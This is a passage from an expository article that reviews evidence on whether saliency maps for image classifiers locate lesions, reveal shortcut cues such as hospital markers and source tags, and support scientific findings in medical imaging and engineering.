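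Other recent papers report much better overlap. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM, and *HybridCATNet* reports an IoU of 0.81 for Grad-CAM on pneumonia in X-rays. An IoU of 0.81 is higher than the CheXlocalize radiologists achieved on their best finding. The images and outlines were different, so this is possible, but I would want to see how the experts drew the outlines and how a fixed average outline scored before concluding that Grad-CAM matches radiologists.

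### Glaucoma: a disease without an outline

Some diseases, such as glaucoma, have no lesion that an expert could outline. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and appears in retinal photographs as a gradual thinning of the rim of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) divided the disc into six sectors and treated the rest of the image as background. For each map, they found which of the seven regions contained the most strongly highlighted pixels. They used 20 networks and nine attribution methods, but dropped two of the methods that did badly when they randomised the training labels.

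Early glaucoma damage mostly affects the rim in the lower and upper temporal sectors, on the side nearer the temple. When the networks diagnosed glaucoma in images from the researchers' own collection, the temporal sector ranked first in 23 per cent of maps and the lower temporal sector in 17 per cent, which roughly fits medical criteria. The upper temporal sector ranked first in only 10 per cent, less often than the background. On an outside collection of everyday clinical photographs, the background ranked first most often, in 28 per cent of maps, and the lower temporal sector fell to 11 per cent.

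The networks were close to guessing on that outside collection, so the poor agreement is unsurprising. On another, they classified reasonably well, and the background again ranked highest. Sigut and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that the retina around the disc contains real signs of glaucoma, such as changes in the nerve fibre layer. If so, a map that highlights the background could reflect valid evidence that the standard criteria omit.

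Their score also does not adjust for area. In the usual scheme the temporal and nasal sectors are wider than the other four, so even randomly scattered highlights would fall in them more often. This may partly explain the prominence of the nasal sector, where the rim typically thins least even in very advanced glaucoma.

### What follows from good or poor overlap?

A model may use the lesion or something else, and its map may highlight the lesion or something else. That gives four combinations:

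| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the lesion** | Good overlap; the reassurance is justified | Poor overlap; a sound model looks faulty |
| **Model uses something else** | Good overlap; a faulty model looks sound | Poor overlap; the suspicion is justified |

A localisation test shows whether a saliency map matches the regions experts mark, but not whether a mismatch comes from the model or the map. CheXlocalize acknowledges that it could not tell which was to blame for its results.

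Suppose a model uses the lesion in 80 of 100 X-rays and something else in the other 20. Its maps overlap well with the lesion in 60 per cent of the first group, and in 50 per cent of the second because the highlighted area is large and the lesion is in a common place. Of the 58 maps with good overlap (48 + 10), 83 per cent come from X-rays where the model used the lesion, barely more than the 80 per cent expected without any map. Of the 42 maps with poor overlap, 32 also come from X-rays where the model used the lesion, so an auditor who treated poor overlap as proof of a fault would usually be wrong. Good overlap is strong evidence that the model used the lesion only if such overlap is rare when the model uses something else, and estimating how rare it is requires knowing what the model used.

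Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, give direct evidence that a map can misrepresent what a model uses. They studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays in words. No method they tested placed more than 22 per cent of a map's total score inside the radiologists' outlines. They also hid patches of the X-rays and recorded which ones changed the answer. Several models did use the image, but their attention was slightly lower, on average, on the patches that affected the answer more. Poor overlap in those models is therefore not evidence that they ignored the disease.

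A map can overlap well with experts' boxes even when it has nothing to do with the classifier. Qiu made such a map by using a separate network, trained without diagnosis labels, to compare each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and highlight whatever was unusual. Averaged over eight types of finding, this map located 50 per cent of the boxes at an IoU of 0.1 or more, compared with 48 per cent for class activation mapping and 53 per cent for Grad-CAM. Multiplying the unusualness map by the class activation map raised the figure to 60 per cent, although Qiu had developed the combination on the same boxes. But it also lowered the correlation with the effect of hiding patches from the classifier from 0.22 to 0.15, so the combined map explained the classifier less well even though it located more findings.

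Some developers now distinguish between whether a saliency map looks plausible to experts and whether it shows how the network reached its prediction. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that Grad-CAM agreed strongly with experts in 75 per cent of cases, and describes this as evidence only of plausibility.

### Does a well-placed map mean that the output is right?

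A doctor with a new patient has no expert outline to compare the map with. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used a rougher measure that a program can compute for any X-ray. It is the share of the map's total score that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image the chest occupies. A value of 1 means the map is no more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be. They asked whether correct positive outputs had higher values than false alarms.

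For the convolutional network, the measure's AUC for telling correct outputs from false alarms was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, so it was better than guessing only in Hanoi. Much of the measure's improvement in Hanoi probably came from a different mix of findings. The model's own confidence had a higher AUC at every site (0.65, 0.61 and 0.69). In Hanoi, 57 per cent of the positive outputs were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50 per cent. At the NIH, selecting by the maps raised the rate from 64 to 65 per cent.

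The measure is crude, since a map can highlight the chest and still miss the lesion; also, no radiologists took part in this experiment. But Chapagai and colleagues give a plausible reason for the result. A confident false alarm arises when the network finds strong evidence of a disease the patient doesn't have, and that evidence is usually in the chest too.

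## Can saliency maps reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

A saliency map can be useful even if it doesn't fit a lesion neatly. If it highlights a hospital's text marker, the viewer has a reason to suspect a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the feature of interest. Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. The convincing cases in image models also rest on tests that remove the cue.

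### Snow, a source tag and the letters on an X-ray

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They then showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Afterwards, the students saw the same ten photographs with LIME maps.

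| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is the best-known evidence that saliency maps expose shortcuts, and the students' answers changed a lot. But every student saw the maps second, so some of the change may come from looking at the same pictures twice. Almost half had already thought of snow before they saw any map.

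Ribeiro and colleagues did not report how accurate the wolf classifier was on outside photographs, but they did report outside accuracy for a companion experiment with text. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94.0 per cent of its own test set and 57.3 per cent of new websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6 per cent on the test set and 69.0 per cent on the websites. The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy, but people who saw which words each classifier relied on were good at picking the better one. However, a misleading word is easier to recognise than a misleading patch of pixels.

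In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They used a standard collection of about 10,000 photographs to compare a deep network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small local patterns statistically. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the older classifier. The researchers made maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs at each step. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag from the same online image collection.

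The older classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers cut out the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. Within the benchmark, the older classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one. The researchers did not test the classifiers on an outside collection, so how much accuracy would drop there is unknown.

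In the third case, several teams reported early in the pandemic that their networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. They had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained some networks on data combined in this way and others on a second dataset from a single region of Spain. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the training sources, but fell to 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which dataset was used for training.

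Their maps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, which here were COVID-negative X-rays. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, the image edges, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. They report the network's outputs as log odds, which are converted here to probabilities. With the marker from the positive image, the negative image's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.9 to 98.7 per cent, so the network also used other information. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output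 as much as the marker did, and only 4 raised the negative image's output more.

In this case, the outside test revealed a fault before the maps did, and the researchers were already suspicious because of how others had assembled the data. The maps suggested what the fault might be, which a drop in AUC cannot do, and the swaps confirmed it. The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones. It often changed the markers and the image borders, which supported the same conclusion, but it also changed the lungs, which suggests that genuine signs of the disease were available to the classifiers too.

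### A cue that is everywhere in the image

A map can highlight a tag or a marker because each sits in one place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe a much less visible cue, the hospital itself.

The study used X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH Clinical Center. On a test set that combines the two, a rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931. Within a single hospital, knowing the hospital does not help, and the same network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. At Indiana University,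 which supplied no training images, its AUC was 0.815.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

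The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network looked at home and the worse it did elsewhere. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise.)

To find out how a network could recognise a hospital, the researchers trained a separate one to do this. It identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. They then divided each image in a sample of 100 into 49 regions. On average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient was especially influential, but it stood out on the map only after the researchers subtracted the average of all the regions. Someone who saw only the finished map might reasonably conclude that covering the token would solve the problem, although the network could still identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

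These maps describe the hospital-recognising network, so they do not show what the pneumonia network used. They also do not settle whether explaining the black box would have revealed the "portable" problem, as Rudin predicted. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The researchers learned why by going through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a label for portable scans. The researchers mention portable scans as a cue that a pneumonia network could learn, but they do not say that theirs had learned it.

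Differences in sharpness or contrast have no specific location either, but developers can look for them without a saliency map. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described classifiers that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It tests the data, so it cannot show whether a given network uses the shortcut, but a developer can run it before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, offers free software that runs similar checks and flags images for a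 person to review.

### Planting a shortcut to test the maps

Success stories are a biased sample, because researchers rarely write papers about shortcuts that the maps failed to reveal. A fairer test is to plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the network uses it, and then check whether the maps show it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell skies from bamboo forests without any animals in the pictures, with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. For all 15 attribution methods, the map for an animal on its background closely resembled the background part of the map for the empty scene, with a structural similarity between 0.78 and 0.98. When the maps were compared with a stricter standard, a plain mask of the background,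 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad that had done well in the ROAR test, scored below 0.08. Even when researchers plant the shortcut themselves, a method's score depends on which map they treat as correct.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

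| Map shown | Sound model | Model that uses the background | Model trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the background model did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. When the maps came from Integrated Gradients, testers gave it the same median rating as the sound model. They rated the model trained on wrong labels lower, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong, which they could have done without a map.

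These testers at least had a fair chance, because the shortcut was present in the pictures they saw. In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the question is what happens when the user does not know what to look for. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 hands into the tagged class, the score is 0.9. They called a network faulty above 0.85 and sound below 0.1, and compared maps in three ways:

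| What the comparison tests | Map | Compared with | A useful method gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a known cue | Faulty network, image with the cue | A mask of the cue | High similarity |
| Noticing an unknown cue | Faulty network, image without the cue | Sound network, same image | Low similarity |
| False alarms | Sound network, image with the cue | Faulty network, same image | Low similarity |

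The maps could confirm that a network relied on a known tag or stripe, but were less effective for the blur. When the cue was unknown and absent from the image, no method conclusively distinguished the faulty network from the sound one. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for networks that did not use it. This is probably because a tag has sharp edges, and several of these methods tend to highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

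Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Each participant saw either SmoothGrad maps, explanations from one of two other methods, or only the model's outputs. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the shortcut. SmoothGrad maps did not reliably help warned participants either. The only method that helped them measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only with visible cues.

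That result is poorer than one would expect from *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024). This review of 68 user studies found benefits more often in tasks about the AI, such as detecting its biases, than in tasks about the image. The contrast with the husky experiment may be partly because that case was easy, with ten pictures, a field of snow as the cue, and two revealing mistakes on display.

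### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

A wrong cue can be hard to find partly because a person may look at too few maps. A map can highlight a tag only if the image has one. If 20 per cent of the images have a tag, as in the horse pictures, a person who looks at ten maps has an 89 per cent chance of seeing a tag at least once. If only 1 per cent have one, a person who looks at 20 maps has an 18 per cent chance, and would need to look at about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Janizek makes the same point about the COVID-19 networks in an announcement by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington: "Problems only become clear once you look at many images."

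A program can do some of the looking. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrink every map to a small grid and link each one to the maps most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of

$$L=D-W$$

is the number of separate groups. Suppose maps 1 and 2 highlight a corner and are linked, and maps 3 and 4 highlight a horse and are linked. Then

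$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups overlap a little, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then inspects a few maps from each group.

This revealed a shortcut in the deep network that had seemed sound on horses. To make the photographs square, the developers had filled the space at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to treat the strip as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. They confirmed it by changing what filled the edges. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and strips of plain sky blue raised the aeroplane score for pictures of other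 things.

Grouping maps by where they are highlighted has a drawback. On the horse pictures, the method put the source tag into two groups, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, because the tag's position differed. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that a watermark that moves around would be split in the same way. They use a second model to outline and name the parts of each image, and calculate the average importance of each part:

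$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y},$$

where $A$ is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside part $i$ and 0 outside it, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. They then average the results for each name over all the images. In a test with zebra pictures that had a watermark in a random corner, "watermark" came out at 0.0135, "mane" at 0.0051 and "hooves" at 0.0013.

The table can show the model's reliance on the watermark wherever it appears in an image, but only if the second model can identify it as a named object. For some classes, the researchers based the list of parts on a chatbot's suggestions, which could easily omit a cue that nobody suspects. The table also can't show reliance on blur or contrast, because they have no outline. Any errors in the saliency maps carry over to the values that summarise them.

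Another approach is to edit the images instead of averaging the maps. Hinns and Martens had earlier proposed a table of how often altering a named part changes the predicted class. This tests the network's behaviour directly, but it is slow, it gives no result for images where no edit changes the class, and simple edits such as blurring often work poorly on large modern models.

### From a suspicious map to a tested shortcut

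The successful cases followed roughly the same steps, which a developer can copy:

1. Look at maps for a few hundred images, including wrong outputs and images from every class, scanner and hospital. If there are too many, group them first. Look through the images without maps as well, since that is how the Mount Sinai researchers found the inverted colours.
2. Form a hypothesis precise enough to be wrong. "The network looks at the corners" is too vague. "This style of side marker raises the probability of COVID-19" can be tested.
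3. Alter the cue and leave the rest of the image alone. Remove it from images that have it and add it to images that don't, preferably by swapping it between real images, because a black patch may disturb the network for other reasons. For a spread-out cue, change the sharpness or contrast of the whole image.
4. Measure the change in the output and compare it with the same alteration elsewhere. If $r$ of $n$ random swaps change the output more than the cue does, the probability of so large an effect by chance is about $(r+1)/(n+1)$. With 4 out of 1,000, that is 0.005. A large effect shows that the network depends on the cue, but not that it is wrong to, since a network may use the background to correct for exposure, for instance.
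5. Test the network on outside data where the cue no longer goes with the label. A good result at one new hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts travel. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either may go with the disease there too. It therefore helps to measure accuracy separately among patients who share the cue, as the single-hospital figures did for pneumonia.

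## Can saliency maps support a scientific finding?

Networks can sometimes predict things from images that specialists cannot, such as a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Researchers hope to learn about the eye by finding out what the network used. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) call this "learning from the learners" in *Explainable AI* and want to combine explanations with causal reasoning. Mengaldo (2024) stressed in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* that science looks for rules that experiments can validate. A saliency map only gives a location, so it does not by itself provide such a rule.

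A researcher who calls a highlighted region "important" may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | This network's output depends on the region | Alter the region, and compare the effect with that of altering other regions |
| Information | The region helps to predict the label | Give only the region to a person or a newly trained network, and compare with other regions of the same size |
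| Mechanism | The region plays a part in the phenomenon itself | Measure the region without the network, and rule out other causes by experiment or comparison |

None of these claims guarantees the next. A network can depend on background that reveals nothing about the disease by itself, as in the exposure example. A hospital's side marker can carry a lot of information about a pneumonia diagnosis without causing the disease. A network also may not depend on an informative cue if another cue provides the same information.

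### A climate problem with a known answer

To have a known answer to check maps against, Mamalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, invented a climate prediction problem. They made the output a sum of separate functions, one for each input $x_i$:

$$y=\sum_i C_i(x_i).$$

Each input's contribution is then known by construction. Suppose there are two grid cells and $y=2x_1-x_2^2$. If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the cells contribute 2 and −4, and a perfect map would show those numbers. The researchers trained a network on such data and compared its maps with the true contributions. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), from the same group, extended the approach to convolutional networks.

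Even here, the right answer depends on the baseline. The contributions are 2 and −4 relative to a baseline of zero, but 0 and −3 relative to a baseline of 1 in both cells. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) is about this choice in earth science, where a researcher might want to compare a warm year with an average year rather than a map of zeros.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest cases. It uses a sum of separate functions, which has no interactions between inputs, but well-founded methods can disagree about interactions, as they did for the model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. The known answer also describes the formula, and when neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, a network may learn a different formula that predicts just as well. A faithful map of that network would then score lower. A high score is therefore good evidence for a method on problems of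 this kind, but a low score could result from what the network learned rather than from a flaw in the method.

### Prostate scans: can a radiologist use the highlighted regions?

An MR-Linac is a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner, which takes a scan before each treatment session. In *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected these scans from 761 men with prostate cancer, most of whom had five sessions, typically two days apart. They trained a network to look at two scans of the same patient and decide which came first. On pairs from the first and last sessions, the network was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a radiologist with more than 15 years of experience who worked without AI.

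The radiologist then repeated the task with scans that showed only the regions highlighted by the network's saliency maps, and was right 72 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 66 to 79), compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This tests the information claim because the radiologist did not use the network's output or see the maps themselves. If the visible regions had contained no information about the order of the scans, the radiologist could not have done better than chance. The experiment did not test how well a radiologist does when given the AI's answers, with or without a map.

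The researchers did not compare the regions the maps highlighted with other regions of the same size, so the result may mean only that the highlighted regions usually included enough of the prostate. They had already cropped every scan around the prostate, so even a badly placed window might have shown part of it. In both tests the radiologist relied mainly on the prostate's size, its brightness and the clarity of its edges.

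Other experiments support the information claim more directly. Accuracy was 92 per cent with only the prostate as input, 90 per cent with only its outline, and 74 per cent with only the outline of the bladder. The most unexpected region the maps highlighted was the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis, which contained the highest-scoring point in 19 per cent of cases, but none of the experiments removed or isolated it. Park and colleagues note that little is known about radiation effects there, and suggest that the network may have used the joint only for context.

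For the mechanism claim, they measured the organs themselves. Between the first and last sessions, the prostate became larger and darker, which fits earlier reports of swelling during radiotherapy. They also tested the network on pairs of images taken before any radiation, one during treatment planning and one just before the first session. They expected the network to do no better than guessing, and took its 39 per cent accuracy as a sign that it detects changes linked to radiation.

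But 39 per cent (confidence interval 34 to 45) is well below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so something in the scans must have changed systematically before treatment began, in the opposite direction to the changes during treatment. Bladder filling is one candidate, since it depends on how much a patient has drunk. To attribute the later changes to radiation, researchers would need scans of similar untreated patients taken at the same intervals.

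### Recognising race: a cue with no clear location

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Radiologists generally believe that people can't do this task. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone gave at most 0.61, so neither could account for the result.

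The researchers made Grad-CAM maps to look for the cue. Five radiologists examined the maps, according to an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). No region stood out consistently. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the network depended partly on those regions but could also use others. Gichoya and colleagues called the maps "non-contributory".

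Retraining was more informative. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks with one square removed. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. They then trained networks on one square at a time, and the AUC ranged from 0.60 for the bottom middle to 0.88 for the top middle. Most of the image therefore carries information about race. Networks even recognised race in X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell that they were X-rays.

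Later work points to cues that no saliency map could have marked. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could identify race using only counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which contain no information about position. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way an X-ray is taken also plays a part. Differences between machines cannot be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks trained on images from a single machine also recognised race. However, settings can vary even on one machine. Disease does not seem to be the whole explanation either, because *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts, found signs of race and sex in networks' internal representations when it compared only patients with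 the same diagnosis, although its detection methods agreed only moderately.

Maps were more useful for MRI scans of the heart, where the cue had a rough location. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used scans from 218 Black and 218 white people. Grad-CAM maps for a network that recognised race scored highest in the heart in only 6 per cent of test images. In 42 per cent the highest scores were elsewhere in the body, often in the fat under the skin, and in 50 per cent they were on imaging artefacts such as faint echoes of the skin.

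This suggested a hypothesis that could have turned out to be wrong, and the researchers tested it by training new networks:

| Images | Accuracy in recognising race |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Cropped to the heart | 55.4% |
| Heart blurred | 91.3% |

The networks learned almost nothing about race from the heart and a great deal from the rest of the image. A crop of the same size from elsewhere would have been a useful control. The result does not show whether the fat or the artefacts mattered more.

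Lee and colleagues also tested whether the area around the heart contributes to racial bias in networks that outline the heart. These networks can be less accurate for a racial group that is rare in the training data. Training on images cropped to remove the surroundings reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, so the surroundings seem to be part of the cause.

### From a retinal map to a measurement

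*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* describes a network that Poplin and colleagues trained in 2018, which predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97. The network's saliency maps highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. Maps in other studies highlighted the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision, and the macula around it, according to *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* and *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*. These are nearly all the prominent structures in a retinal photograph, and an ophthalmologist guessing where the sexes differ would probably have listed the same ones.

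In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues went further by using the maps only as a source of ideas. They trained a much weaker network, with an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another. They then looked at its Guided Grad-CAM maps and at photographs altered until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions had more structures resembling thick vessels and a more sharply outlined optic disc.

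They used these pictures to write 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in men". They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. They then tested those nine on another 400, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up. Male eyes had greater total vessel length, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper quadrant nearer the temple, and a darker area around the optic disc. If none of the 14 differences had been real and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the expected number passing both rounds would be 14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035.

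The procedure therefore produced real findings, though fewer than five independent ones, since longer vessels, more branches and more branching points usually occur together. Delavari and colleagues also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they picked the male eye from a pair 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, they did significantly better, without help from AI.

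It is less clear how much the saliency maps contributed. Guided Grad-CAM had failed the 2018 randomisation tests and tends to highlight edges, and the vessels and disc have some of the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph. The maps also only mark places, so they could not indicate that men's vessels were more prominent or that the area around the disc was darker. Much of that probably came from the altered photographs. Yamashita and colleagues had also already found sex differences in the disc, its surroundings and the vessels by measuring about 40 features chosen from clinical knowledge. To test the maps fairly, researchers could give some ophthalmologists the maps and others only the photographs, then count how many of each group's hypotheses survive testing.

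The verified differences support the claim that retinal images contain information about sex. They do not explain why men and women differ or show that the network used those differences. Showing that the network used them would require altering the vessels in the images and observing the effect on the output. In a later study of people with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, the maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and vessels in men. The researchers offer this pattern as a hypothesis, which needs to be tested with the same kind of measurement on new images.

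### Crack tips: training a map to agree with theory

Engineers study metal fatigue by stretching a sample repeatedly and tracking how a crack grows. A camera system records how each point on the surface moves, and a segmentation network marks the tip of the crack. In earlier work, maps for one network highlighted the path of the crack, where the measurements are often unreliable. Maps for another highlighted the area ahead of the tip, where mechanics predicts high stress. According to the Williams series, a standard formula from 1957, the stress close to the tip is roughly proportional to

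$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the tip, so it doubles when the distance falls to a quarter.

The researchers had not trained the second network to produce such a map. The resemblance could have failed to appear, so it was some evidence about what that network had learned. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, then made agreement with the stress field part of the training. They minimised

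$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{exp}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures errors in the marked tip, $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far the map is from a target map, and $\lambda$, here 2, sets the balance. The first 30 rounds of training used only $L_{\text{pred}}$, and the next 370 used both.

They compared two targets based on the stress field with two deliberately misleading ones, which directed the map to the corners of the image. They trained ten networks with each target and ten with none. The table gives averages. The deletion score measures overlap with the network's original output. The single-patch rate is the share of outputs, on data from a sample of a different size, that consist of one connected patch.

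| Target for the map | Segmentation error (lower is better) | Deletion score before → after (lower is better) | Single-patch rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, on/off | 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.67 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.86 |

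The researchers trained the maps to agree with the stress field, so that agreement is no evidence that the networks discovered any mechanics. Networks trained with misleading targets marked the crack tip about as accurately as networks with no target, even though their maps had moved towards an empty corner.

The segmentation error and the deletion score are less circular, since neither measures agreement with the stress field. Both were significantly better with the stress-field targets. Talies and colleagues chose the version of each network that did best on the validation images and reported its error on those same images. This makes all the results look better than they should, but they did it for every target.

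They also conclude that physical guidance makes networks more robust on new data, but only the on/off version did. The graded version had the lowest single-patch rate of all, and the two stress-field targets together were not significantly better than no target ($p=0.38$). The single-patch rate also does not measure the patch's position, so a network that always marked one patch in the wrong place would get a perfect score.

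The stress-field targets are also circular, because the researchers made them by placing a fixed stress pattern at the crack tip that a person had marked. These targets therefore showed the tip's location in a much larger and easier form than the original label of a few pixels. The corner targets did not contain this information. The improvement may have come from this extra help and not from the physics. A better control would be a plain disc, or the stress pattern turned back to front, placed at the same marked tip. If the real stress pattern still gave lower errors, the improvement could be attributed to its shape.

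## What does a saliency map add when the output is a segmentation?

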